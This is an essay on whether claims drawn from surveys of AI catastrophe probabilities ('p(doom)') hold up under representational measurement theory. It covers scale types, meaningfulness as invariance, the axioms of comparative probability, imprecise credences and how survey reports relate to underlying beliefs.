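# Which claims from surveys of AI catastrophe probabilities hold up under measurement theory

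## Measurement scales and meaningful statements

In surveys of AI catastrophe probabilities, organisers ask researchers, forecasters or members of the public how likely they think it is that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The organisers then publish medians, means, ratios between groups, and counts of people above some threshold. A respondent's answer is a *report*. It may differ from the respondent's *credence*, which is the degree of belief behind the answer, usually written as a number from 0 to 1. Representational measurement theory, a field shared by mathematical psychology and the philosophy of science, studies how numbers represent things like length, temperature or strength of opinion, and which statements about the numbers are also statements about the things they represent.

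People in the technology industry call such figures p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and in September 2026 one of them became front-page news. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "AI could kill all humans" and that he put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Some other headlines dropped the "more than", including Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Maxwell also reported that Hubinger considered current risks low.

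Commentators replied within days that such numbers mean nothing. They had at least four different complaints in mind, and the complaints need different answers.

One objection is that the prediction is false. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about a related warning from Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, that the human species might be gone in five years. Another objection is that the number is poorly grounded. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a figure of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

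A correct forecast can also be useless. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but it did not show that the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start discussing what to do about AI.

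The remaining complaint is that the number is meaningless. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) uses that word in a heading and calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", but the arguments under the heading are about missing data and methods, so they belong with Gold's complaint about grounding. So does most of *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026), which mainly argues that nobody has a formula for the odds.

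In measurement theory, a statement is meaningless if its truth depends on which of several equally valid scales is used. This is a narrow sense of the word, and it has little to do with the quality of the evidence. If a broken thermometer reads 40 °C on a frosty morning, the statement that it is 40 °C is false and badly supported, but it is still meaningful because it is clear what would make it true. Now suppose accurate thermometers read 10 °C yesterday and 20 °C today. The tempera­ture readings are good evidence, but "It is twice as hot today" is meaningless because it is true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit.

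Gold concedes that subjective probabilities can help people compare beliefs, but this leaves open which comparisons they support. Scribner puts Elon Musk's figure at around 20%, which could mean that Musk is twice as confident of catastrophe as somebody who answers 10%, or only that he is more confident. Either comparison requires both people to be answering the same question. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Wright reports that Hubinger once gave a figure of around 80% for existential risk from AI. The recent figure is for extinction within ten years, which is a narrower event, so the two figures don't show a change of mind.

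### From rods to numbers

Take a heap of straight rods and no ruler. A person can lay two rods side by side and see which one sticks out. The person can also lay two rods end to end and treat the result as one longer rod. Write a ≿ b when rod a reaches at least as far as rod b, and a∘b for a and b laid end to end. All of this is information about rods, with no numbers in it yet. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a collection of things together with the relations among them an empirical relational system. A *representation* is a function f that gives each rod a number so that the numbers mirror the relations:

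- f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b
- f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b)

We find the numbers by choosing a rod u, assigning it the number 1, and making copies of it. If three copies laid end to end match rod a, then f(a) = 3. We measure fractions the same way, using shorter rods that fit a whole number of times into u.

Numbers can represent the lengths of rods only if the rods meet certain conditions. If a were longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a, no assignment of numbers could preserve that ordering, because no number is greater than itself. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and the mathematician Otto Hölder in 1901 worked out the conditions, and Narens and Luce (1986) give a modern list in *Measurement*. Any two rods must be comparable, and the ordering must be transitive. Adding the same rod to each of two others must not change which is longer. When rods are laid end to end,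 the way they are grouped must make no difference, and the combination must be longer than any of its parts. If one rod is longer than another, some third rod must be short enough to fit into the gap. Enough copies of any rod, laid end to end, must be longer than any other rod. A proof that suitable numbers exist whenever such conditions hold is called a *representation theorem*.

The next matter is how much freedom the person assigning the numbers had. For rods the answer is: the choice of unit and nothing else. Suppose f and g are both representations in the sense above. Lay m copies of rod a end to end and see how many copies of u fit alongside. Say n copies fit and n + 1 overshoot. Then

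n·f(u) ≤ m·f(a) < (n + 1)·f(u),

so f(a)/f(u) lies between n/m and (n + 1)/m. The rods are the same whoever numbers them, so g(a)/g(u) lies between the same two fractions. As m grows the fractions close in on each other, which forces the two ratios to be equal. Hence g is just f multiplied by the constant g(u)/f(u). A result of this kind is a *uniqueness theorem*. The changes that turn one good representation into another, such as the change from metres to feet, are the *admissible transformations*.

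Suppes and Zinnes add the condition that the two representations must use the same numerical relations. If we replaced every length x with 2 to the power x, laying rods end to end would correspond to multiplying numbers instead of adding them, and the numbers would represent the rods just as faithfully. How freely we can change the numbers therefore depends both on the relations among the things measured and on which numerical operation we choose to represent each relation.

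### Scale types

In the 1930s, some physicists thought that psychologists could not measure anything, because sensations cannot be added together as lengths can. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether human sensation is measurable. One member held that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus is "not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until someone defines what it means to add sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale was the committee's test case, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that addition is only one route to measurement, and that scales should be classified by the transformations that leave them equally good.

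Temperature is an example that doesn't involve laying objects end to end. On ordinary temperature scales, the size of a degree and the location of zero are both conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, and F = 1.8C + 32 converts one into the other. If yesterday was 10 °C and today is 20 °C, the ratio of the readings is 2, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 50 and 68, and the ratio is 1.36. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C and then to 40 °C, the second rise is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 104, so the rises are 18 and 36, and the second is still twice the first. The zero of absolute temperature is not a convention, so ratios of temperatures are meaningful there, and on the kelvin scale today is about 3.5% hotter than yesterday.

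Stevens named four types of scale: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. Suppes and Zinnes added the absolute scale, used for counting, in which both the unit and the zero point are fixed.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | A statement that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts | these two players are different people |
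| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | this mineral is harder than that one |
| Interval | x → αx + β, with α > 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit | the later rise was twice the earlier rise |
| Ratio | x → αx, with α > 0 | length, mass | this rod is twice as long as that one |
| Absolute | none | number of people in a room | there are seven people here |

Scales further down the table have fewer admissible transformations, so more kinds of statements about them are meaningful. Stevens did not explain why only these types should exist. Narens and Luce review later work that partly explains this, and they also describe scales between the interval and ratio types.

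### Meaningfulness as invariance

A statement about measured values is *meaningful* if it has the same truth value under every admissible transformation. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this with the novelists Stendhal and Jane Austen. "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning because the number changes with the unit. "Stendhal weighed 150 pounds" is meaningful because it compares Stendhal with a standard object, and that comparison holds in any unit. "The ratio of Stendhal's weight to Jane Austen's was 1.42" is also meaningful because pounds and kilograms give the same ratio, even though the statement may well be false.

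Narens and Luce, who did much to develop the theory, wrote that it is by no means clear when invariance is an adequate criterion of meaningfulness, or what should replace it when it is not. Invariance is safest as a way to rule statements out. If a claim changes from true to false when one set of numbers is replaced by an equally good one, the claim was partly about the choice of numbers.

In surveys, the test matters most for averages. The table below shows hypothetical hardness scores for three mineral samples from each of two quarries. Geologists can rank minerals by seeing which one scratches which, and the scores in this example record only that ranking. The table also shows the scores recoded in two ways, with the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula and by taking square roots. Both recodings preserve the ranking of the samples.

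| Coding | Quarry A | Quarry B | Means (A, B) | Medians (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 4, 25 | 4, 9, 16 | 10, 9.7 | 4, 9 |
| 1.8x + 32 | 33.8, 39.2, 77 | 39.2, 48.2, 60.8 | 50, 49.4 | 39.2, 48.2 |
| √x | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 2.7, 3 | 2, 3 |

Quarry A has the higher mean both in the original scores and after the linear recoding. The mean of αx + β is α times the old mean plus β, so when α is positive, the group with the higher mean still has it after recoding. "Quarry A has the higher mean" is therefore meaningful on an interval scale. Taking square roots reverses the order, because A's lead depended on one outlying score of 25, which square roots reduce much more than the other scores. On an ordinal scale the square roots are just as good as the original scores, so the question of which quarry has the higher mean has no answer.

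B has the higher median under any increasing function of the scores, because the function keeps the samples in the same order and the middle sample stays in the middle. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the two medians is meaningful. B's median is 2.25 times A's in the original scores but 1.5 times A's in the square roots, so we can say that B is "harder at the median" but not "more than twice as hard at the median".

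When the number of samples is even, the median is usually the average of the two middle scores, and computing it requires adding them, which uses more than their order. Stevens similarly wrote that estimating a percentile by linear interpolation within a class interval is "in all strictness, wholly out of bounds" when only order is known.

### Should scale type restrict statistics?

Stevens used the invariance test to advise statisticians that a statistic is appropriate to a scale if it is invariant under that scale's transformations. By this rule, medians and percentiles are appropriate for ordinal scales, but means and standard deviations require at least an interval scale. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain the danger of ignoring this advice. Suppose a mathematics test only ranks children. Boys might significantly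 outscore girls on the raw scores but not on the squared scores. Both sets of scores record the ranking equally well, so the finding would depend on an arbitrary, unreported choice between them.

Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, notes that most psychology students still learn Stevens's levels and the rules that go with them. Stevens was less strict about these rules than textbooks are. He granted that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, and thought that banning them would probably serve no good purpose.

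The best-known attack on the rules is *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a two-page comic story in which a forbidden calculation leads to a sensible conclusion. A professor who retires out of guilt over secretly averaging students' test scores is given a vending machine that sells two-digit cloth numbers to football teams. The freshmen complain that the sophomores are laughing at their low numbers. A statistician takes the mean of the freshmen's numbers and calculates that a fair machine would almost never produce one so low. The professor protests that football numbers are nominal, only labels, and so may not be averaged. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and challenges the professor to draw fresh samples from the machine. The professor draws a great many, finds only two with a mean as low as the freshmen's, and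 concludes that someone tampered with the machine.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) criticised Stevens's categories on different grounds. As Zand Scholten and Borsboom summarise the argument, real data often don't fit neatly into the categories, and the level of measurement is not a property of the data, since the same numbers can relate to different properties at different levels. For example, a house number identifies a house, but people can also use it to work out which way to walk and roughly how many houses are on the street.

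The reply to both is that the restriction applies to conclusions about whatever the numerals are supposed to measure, not to arithmetic. Anyone may average any column of numerals, and the result will be correct as a fact about the column. Zand Scholten and Borsboom apply this to Lord's story. The shirt numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the professor's conclusion is about whether the machine was handing out low numbers, not about the players. The professor therefore never uses a mean to settle a question about a nominal property, which a counterexample to Stevens would require.

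They also argue that a machine's bias towards low numbers forms an interval scale, with the mean as its measure. This argument assumes that the tampering consisted of swapping high numbers for low ones, but their answer to Lord holds without it. Lord seems to have accepted the main point. In a follow-up a year later, Lord wrote that anyone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a property that can at best be ranked should use methods that rely on rank alone. Other authors have rarely cited this follow-up.

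If scale type belongs to the pairing of numbers with a property, Velleman and Wilkinson are right that numbers have no scale type of their own, and measurement theorists can agree. Their practical objection is harder to dismiss, because Zand Scholten and Borsboom themselves admit that researchers in psychology can almost never be sure of the scale type. They advise researchers to commit to an assumption about it, argue for that assumption, and check whether their conclusions depend on anything more.

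The same distinction applies to opinion surveys. The mean of the percentages people enter describes their answers. The claim that one group is on average more confident of catastrophe than another is about their credences. Whether that claim follows from the mean answers depends on what kind of scale credences have and on how people turn them into survey answers.

### Representation and the rest of measurement

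Some critics object to the whole theory, arguing that it reduces measurement to representation. Most laboratory work concerns instruments, calibration and error, and little of that appears in a theorem about rods. The theorems also assume tidy relations that no real set of observations satisfies exactly. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that the empirical structure in such a theorem is a drastic reduction of everything that went on in the experiment. Suppes and Zinnes also point out that some numerical system will match any finite collection of things, whatever the relations among them. A match therefore shows little unless the numerical relations are simple and familiar, and Suppes and Zinnes could not say precisely which relations qualify.

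In *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement* (2015), the philosopher Conrad Heilmann proposes avoiding the objection by treating the theory as a library of theorems about which qualitative relations can have which numerical representations. Its users would apply the theorems to sharpen concepts and leave the account of instruments and error to others. The theory would no longer be an account of what measurement is, which was the ambition that drew most of the criticism, but its theorems would be unaffected.

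The modest reading is more useful for a quantity as contested as a person's degree of belief in an AI catastrophe. It lets a researcher apply a theorem of the form "if the relations are like this, then these statements are meaningful" without first settling whether a questionnaire really measures belief. The researcher still has to supply the "if" by describing the relations that hold among degrees of belief.

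## What kind of scale a degree of belief has

A person can compare the lengths of two rods by laying them side by side. The nearest equivalent for beliefs is comparing how confident the person is of each. Somebody may be more confident that it will rain tomorrow than that it will snow, without having a number in mind for either. The notation A ≿ B means that a person is at least as confident of A as of B, A ≻ B means that the person is more confident of A, and A ~ B means that the person is equally confident of both.

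Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what it is to be more confident of A than of B. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage tied it to choice. On their view, it is roughly to prefer winning a dollar if A happens to winning a dollar if B happens. Others think it is a judgement that helps to explain choices. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives an example in favour of this second view, in which two people in a state of nirvana could be indifferent between all prospects and still disagree about what is likely. How to find out what a person believes is a separate problem. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, argues that comparisons of confidence need not be observable, so long as successful theories of belief and action rely on them.

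### De Finetti's axioms

Treat each statement as the set of possible outcomes in which it is true. Let Ω stand for a statement that is true whatever happens, and ∅ for a contradiction. De Finetti proposed five axioms for a person's comparisons:

- Ω ≻ ∅. The person is more confident of a certainty than of an impossibility.
- A ≿ ∅ for every A. Nothing is less likely than the impossible.
- If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The comparisons never run in a circle.
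- For every A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The person has a view about every pair.
- If C is incompatible with both A and B, then A ≿ B exactly when (A or C) ≿ (B or C). Adding the same separate possibility to both sides leaves the comparison as it was.

Joining incompatible statements with "or" corresponds to laying rods end to end when measuring length. The fifth axiom corresponds to the condition that adding the same rod to each of two others must not change which is longer.

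A probability function P assigns every statement a non-negative number, assigns Ω the number 1, and satisfies P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are incompatible. It represents a person's comparisons if P(A) ≥ P(B) exactly when A ≿ B. Simple arithmetic shows that any comparisons a probability function represents satisfy all five axioms. De Finetti conjectured the converse in 1951, that some probability function represents any comparisons that satisfy the axioms.

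Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved in 1959 that they do not. Their counterexample has five possible outcomes, a to e, and a person with these opinions:

| More confident of | than of |
|---|---|
| d | a or c |
| b or c | a or d |
| a or e | c or d |

If a probability function matched these opinions, the numbers in the left column would add up to more than the numbers in the right column. Write p(a) for the probability of a, and so on. After cancelling what appears on both sides, we get

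p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d).

So the person ought to be more confident of "b or e" than of "a, c or d". But de Finetti's axioms allow the opposite opinion, because neither statement appears in the table and the axioms don't link them to the statements that do. Someone who holds the opposite opinion satisfies every axiom, yet no probability function matches their opinions.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg closed the gap with an infinite set of cancellation conditions, according to Conder and Slinko's *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. Dana Scott found a simpler version in 1964. His axiom concerns two equally long lists of statements that will contain the same number of true statements whatever happens. A person may not be at least as confident of every statement in one list as of its partner in the other, and more confident of some. The person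 in the counterexample breaks this rule. If "a, c or d" is added to the left column of the table and "b or e" to the right, then a, c and d each appear twice in each column, and b and e once. The columns must therefore contain equally many true statements, but the person is more confident of the left-hand statement in every row.

Konek explains the proof in terms of bets, matching each comparison A ≿ B with a bet that pays 1 if A is true and costs 1 if B is true. Scott's axiom holds exactly when no combination of acceptable bets is also a combination of unacceptable ones. The two collections can then be pictured as regions that do not overlap, and a flat surface between them determines a probability function. When there are finitely many outcomes, a probability function that matches the comparisons exists if and only if they satisfy Scott's axiom and de Finetti's first, second and fourth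 axioms.

### Three outcomes, many probabilities

Scott's theorem guarantees at least one matching probability function, and often there are many. Suppose a survey respondent divides the coming century into three outcomes: A is no catastrophe from AI, B is a catastrophe short of extinction, and C is extinction. The respondent thinks A more likely than B, B more likely than C, and A more likely than B and C put together, but does not think C impossible. These opinions settle every comparison among the eight statements one can build from three outcomes. All the rows below match them:

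| P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(B) divided by P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 19 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

Since A is more likely than B and C together, P(B) + P(C) is below 1/2, and since C is the less likely of the two, P(C) can be any number between 0 and 1/4. If the respondent's beliefs consist only of these comparisons, then "this person's probability of extinction is 5%" is meaningless in the technical sense, because an equally good representation makes it 20%. "This person thinks a catastrophe is less likely than not" is still meaningful, since P(A) is above 1/2 in every row.

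More comparisons narrow the range. Suppose the respondent also has opinions about a lottery in which exactly one of 100 equally likely tickets wins, so each ticket has a probability of 1/100. If the respondent thinks extinction is more likely than a win for one of four named tickets, but less likely than a win for one of five, then P(C) lies between 0.04 and 0.05. With n tickets, the bounds are k/n and (k + 1)/n, which converge on a single number as n grows. This is the same method as finding the ratio of two rods' lengths by counting copies of a unit, with lottery tickets as the copies.

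Savage's 1954 conditions guarantee the equivalent of endlessly fine lotteries. One condition is that whenever a person prefers one option to another, the possible states of the world can be divided into finitely many pieces, each so small that changing what either option yields on that piece does not reverse the preference. Given Savage's other conditions, exactly one probability function then fits the person's preferences. This condition requires infinitely many possible states, and theorists usually regard it as a convenient simplification rather than a requirement of rationality.

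A fine lottery guarantees uniqueness, but uniqueness is possible without one. Elliott describes a case with four outcomes in which a person judges the first as likely as the other three together, the second as likely as the last two together, and the last two equally likely. The only probabilities that fit these judgements are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Uniqueness depends on having enough judgements of equal likelihood to divide certainty into known fractions.

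### The scale type

If exactly one probability function P matches a person's comparisons, then any two additive representations of those comparisons differ only by a positive multiplier. Let f be any additive representation, meaning an assignment of numbers that preserves the order, never goes below 0, and adds up over incompatible statements, but need not give certainty the value 1. Dividing f by f(Ω), the value it gives certainty, produces a probability function that still matches the comparisons. P is the only such function, so f(A) = f(Ω) × P(A) for every statement A.

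An additive scale of credence is a ratio scale, like length, so only its unit is a matter of choice. Setting certainty to 1 fixes the unit and leaves an absolute scale. Percentages set certainty to 100 instead. Additivity also fixes the zero, whereas the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Joining a contradiction to itself with "or" changes nothing, so the credence in a contradiction, f(∅), must satisfy f(∅) = f(∅) + f(∅), which is true only if f(∅) = 0.

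Elliott relays a warning about the last step. Agreeing to use only one of several equally good scales doesn't make more statements meaningful. If it did, we could make any statement about length meaningful by banning every unit except the metre. The warning matters little for credences, because a claim such as "the probability of extinction is 5%" can be read as a ratio, with the person's confidence in extinction being one twentieth of certainty. This ratio is the same whether certainty is numbered 1 or 100. Stendhal's weight in pounds is likewise a comparison between his weight and that of a standard object.

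The theorems apply to one person at a time, but surveys compare people. Suppose Ann thinks an AI catastrophe is as likely as a win for one of 20 tickets in the 100-ticket lottery, while Bob's matching number is 10 tickets. "Ann is twice as confident as Bob" can then mean that her matching number is twice his, provided they both regard the tickets as equally likely. Certainty doesn't have to feel the same to Ann and Bob for this to hold, and no comparison described so far could show whether it does.

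### Changing the rule for combining events

In this derivation, we counted only additive representations as equally good. A critic can question that restriction, because any increasing function of a probability keeps statements in the same order. If we also change the rule for combining incompatible statements, the new numbers carry the same information as the old.

Odds are the familiar example. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 1/9 and 20% becomes 1/4. If two incompatible statements have odds x and y, the odds of their disjunction (one or the other) are

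(x + y + 2xy) / (1 − xy).

With x = y = 1/9, the formula correctly gives 1/4. Odds of 1/9 and 1/4 correspond to probabilities of 10% and 20%, so here the probability doubles while the odds grow by a factor of 2.25. The difference is larger at high probabilities. For example, going from 50% to 90% multiplies the probability by 1.8 and the odds by nine.

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda raised a related problem for theories that derive degrees of belief from preferences. In expected utility theory, a person values an option by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Savage's theorem shows that people with suitable preferences can be represented as doing this. Zynda argued that the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume the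 expected utility framework.

For example, we could measure degrees of belief with b = 9P + 1, which gives impossibility a 1 and certainty a 10. These numbers are not additive, since the value for "A or B" is b(A) + b(B) − 1 when A and B are incompatible. But if we also change the decision rule to subtract 1 from b and divide by 9 before multiplying by the value of the result, every choice stays the same. A person with credences of 20% and 10% in two statements now has degrees of belief of 2.8 and 1.9, so the ratio is about 1.5 instead of 2.

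Elliott accepts that much of this is convention but denies that this makes ratios of credences suspect. We have the same freedom in measuring length, and nobody concludes that "twice as long" is meaningless. Elliott therefore defines meaningfulness relative to a fixed choice of numerical system. Being "twice as confident" of A as of B then means considering A as likely as "C or D", where C and D cannot both be true and the person considers each as likely as B. Someone who prefers odds can describe the same fact with a different formula. Someone who uses the scale from 1 to 10, with A at 2.8 and B at 1.9, can say that A is twice as far from impossibility as B, since 2.8 − 1 is twice 1.9 − 1.

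So the objection counts against treating "how much more confident" as a question with one answer, but it doesn't show that ratio claims are meaningless. If one pair of people has credences of 1% and 10%, and another pair has 50% and 60%, the second pair is further apart in percentage points (10 against 9), but the first is further apart in odds (a factor of 11 against 1.5). Both comparisons are meaningful, but "the first pair disagrees more" is neither true nor false until someone picks a measure of disagreement. Survey organisers face the same choice when they decide whether to average answers as probabilities, odds or log-odds.

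Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda and examines when two such descriptions of a person say the same thing in different ways. It concludes that theories can imply exactly the same preferences and still differ about the person's psychology. On that view, a person's choices alone are not enough to show which theory is right.

### Is 0.99 three times as confident as 0.33?

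Suppose a person assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.33 to two statements. Elliott's manuscript *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* starts with the question of whether the person is really three times as confident in the first statement, or whether the factor of three is an artefact of the scale, like the ratio of two Fahrenheit readings. If the ratio is real, some non-numerical fact about the person's beliefs has to explain it.

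Comparativists say that comparisons of confidence explain it. In the simplest cases they can point to equal parts, as with the lottery tickets. For cases without such a lottery, Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti showed in 1976 how to extend the comparisons. Suppose there are four outcomes, the last three are equally likely, and the first is as likely as any two of those three together. Certainty can't be split into equal parts one of which is the first outcome, but it amounts to five parts as likely as each of the last three outcomes, and the first outcome amounts to two. In the Suppes–Zanotti construction, five copies of the first outcome are therefore ranked equal to two copies of certainty. The ordinary comparisons fit exactly one probability function when there is exactly one suitable way of extending them to such copies.

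It is not obvious what a copy of an outcome is. Konek suggests thinking in terms of estimates. For example, a travel agent may expect more travellers to go to Hawaii than to Acapulco without having an exact estimate for either, and can compare other quantities in the same way. Elliott grants that this makes sense for repeatable events, where five copies of "heads" can mean heads on five tosses, but sees no intuitive meaning for copies of a statement such as "most roses are red". Human extinction raises the same difficulty because it can happen at most once.

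Elliott's main argument is that preferences sometimes settle ratios that comparisons of confidence leave open. The manuscript gives three probability functions over three outcomes. All of them make the first outcome exactly as likely as the other two together, and they agree on every comparison, but they disagree about how much more likely the second outcome is than the third. The last two columns apply expected utility theory to a pair of bets, with prizes measured in units of value to the person.

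| Probabilities of the three outcomes | Second divided by third | 5 units on the third, or 2 on the second? | 7 units on the third, or 2 on the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 | 2 | third | third |
| 4/8, 3/8, 1/8 | 3 | second | third |
| 5/10, 4/10, 1/10 | 4 | second | second |

People who match different rows make different choices, although they rank every statement in the same order. The point at which a person is indifferent between the bets shows how much more likely they consider one outcome than the other. If they value a payout of 3 units on the third outcome as much as 1 unit on the second, they must consider the second three times as likely. Elliott proves a similar theorem, in which preferences determine a single probability function even where comparisons of likelihood do not.

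The manuscript considers whether conditional comparisons, such as "A is more likely given B than C is given D", would solve the comparativist's problem. These comparisons single out the first row of the table, but the second and third rows still agree on all of them. A comparativist could add further relations, such as a judgement that two events are independent, or suppose that the person's full set of opinions covers far more than three outcomes. Elliott replies that we would need an independent reason to believe in this extra structure, because preferences already explain the ratios. Elliott also points out that not every ratio has to come from within a single quantity. Explaining what it is for one material to be three times as dense as another requires mass and volume.

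The two sides differ less in practice. Most people have some opinions about how likely various outcomes are with dice, cards and lotteries, and anyone who can judge whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than those outcomes has the richer comparisons that comparativists need. Anyone who can't may still have preferences that fix the ratio, though credences about extinction are hard to infer from preferences. The exchange-rate argument assumes that a prize is worth as much in one outcome as in another, but a prize awarded after extinction is worth nothing to the winner. Choices about how much to give up to prevent extinction avoid that problem, but they depend on how bad the person thinks extinction would be as well as how likely they think it is.

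### People who break the axioms

Every theorem so far assumes more orderly beliefs than a typical survey respondent has. If A implies B, any probability function makes A no more likely than B. So no probability function fits a respondent who is more confident that AI will cause human extinction this century than that humans will go extinct this century from any cause. People can easily hold such opinions when the two questions are far apart and nobody points out the connection.

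Elliott thinks imperfect reasoners clearly still believe some things much more than others, or about half as much, and wants a theory of measurement that covers them. One attempt in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* changes what counts as joining two statements. It adds over statements whose conjunction the person ranks at the very bottom, rather than statements that are logically incompatible. The resulting scale is again unique up to a multiplier, and some people who make logical mistakes now fit it. Elliott admits the gain is small, because the theory still rules out all logical mistakes for anyone who ranks contradictions at the bottom, as nearly everyone would.

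Nobody has proved, from comparisons of confidence alone, that ordinary people's credences form a ratio scale. Treating a survey respondent's credences as a ratio scale is an assumption, and a reasonable one if the person's opinions about the topic nearly satisfy the axioms. Theorists idealise in the same way when they treat physical measurements as exact.

### People with no exact credence

De Finetti's fourth axiom requires a person to compare their confidence in every pair of statements, and many readers will disagree with the theory here. Konek is neither more confident that copper will pass one price in 2025 than that nickel will pass another, nor less confident, nor equally confident. Having no view differs from being equally confident, because if Konek were equally confident in both statements, making one very slightly easier to satisfy should make Konek more confident in that one,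 and it doesn't.

Elliott gives a similar example about ratios. A magician tosses a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know in which direction or by how much, and draws a card from a deck missing an unknown number of cards. If your credences were exact, you would be exactly n times as confident of heads as of a red card for some number n, but plausibly there is no such number.

Some philosophers go further and hold that people should not have exact credences when the evidence is thin. Konek quotes James Joyce's complaint that an exact credence can amount to pretending to have "lots and lots of information that you simply don't have". Gold describes such thin evidence when complaining that p(doom) figures lack a track record.

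The usual remedy is to represent a person by a set of probability functions instead of one. The person is at least as confident of A as of B when every function in the set makes A at least as probable as B, and has no view when some functions make A more probable and others make B more probable. Suppose a respondent thinks an AI catastrophe is less likely than heads on a fair coin and more likely than winning a 1-in-1,000 lottery, but has no view on whether it is more or less likely than winning a 1-in-20 lottery. A set of functions that give the catastrophe probabilities from 1% to 20% would fit these judgments.

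A person represented by a set of probability functions must still accept any comparison on which all the functions agree. In Konek's example, a game-show contestant thinks a car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, and more likely to be behind door b than door c, and has no further opinions. Every probability function that fits these opinions makes "a or c" more likely than "b or c", so the contestant has to accept that too in order to match a set of probability functions. The contestant can leave open whether a is more likely than "b or c".

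A statement about such a person is safe if it holds for every function in the set. It is safe to say that the respondent with the range from 1% to 20% is less than half as confident of catastrophe as of heads, but not that they are exactly a tenth as confident. Comparisons between people work similarly. If one person's range is 1% to 5% and another's is 10% to 30%, the second is more confident, by a factor of at least 2 and at most 30. If the ranges are 1% to 20% and 5% to 10%, neither person is more confident than the other. Sets have exact edges, which is a problem because few respondents could say why their range stops at 20% and not at 21%.

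Elliott regards exact credences as a fairly harmless idealisation because theorists know how to replace them with sets. That is fair for the theory, but less reassuring for a survey reader who may want to know whether 5% and 10% reflect different beliefs.

A sceptic may hold that surveys of p(doom) measure nothing definite, and Hinton's remark about wild guesses and Shendruk's about a hunch could both be read this way. If the sceptic means that people have no exact credence, that is probably true of most people, but it rules out only the finer comparisons. A stronger claim is that a person has no view on how likely an AI catastrophe is compared with any lottery. That person's matching set would run from just above 0% to just below 100%, and their survey answer would carry no information about credence. This may be true of some respondents, but anyone who firmly thinks that extinction is less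 likely than not already has a narrower range.

Some sceptics go further and deny that beliefs come in degrees, which would leave the numbers with nothing to represent. Elliott finds this view implausible because research in many disciplines relies successfully on degrees of belief. That success is a good reason to think people have degrees of belief about rain, elections and card games. But whether a particular respondent had a settled degree of belief about AI catastrophe before the survey is a factual question about that person, and we can't answer it with a representation theorem.

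## From belief to survey answer: what each assumption preserves

A respondent with a settled credence still has to turn it into an answer. Someone may be exactly as confident of an AI catastrophe as of drawing a particular ticket out of 50, yet type 10% because 2% looks too small for such a serious subject.

Write c for the credence and r for the report, and suppose that

r = g(c),

where g is an increasing function, so that a higher credence always produces a higher answer. Readers of a survey see r and want to know c, so they have to run g backwards. Call the reversed function h, so that c = h(r). It is increasing too. What readers can learn depends on what they assume about g:

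- *Literal reading*: every report equals the credence behind it.
- *Shared distortion*: all respondents have the same g, but nobody knows what it is.
- *Personal distortion*: each respondent has their own g, and nobody knows any of them.

A claim *survives* an assumption if, under any functions the assumption allows, the claim is true of the credences whenever it is true of the reports.

This is the invariance test again, for a slightly different purpose. Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally correct, whereas only one g is correct and we don't know which. So "The group's mean credence is 23%" can be meaningful, and even true, when the answers can't establish it. Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, follows the methodologist Joel Michell in treating Stevens's restrictions as limits on valid inference rather than on meaning, and that is the better way to think about surveys.

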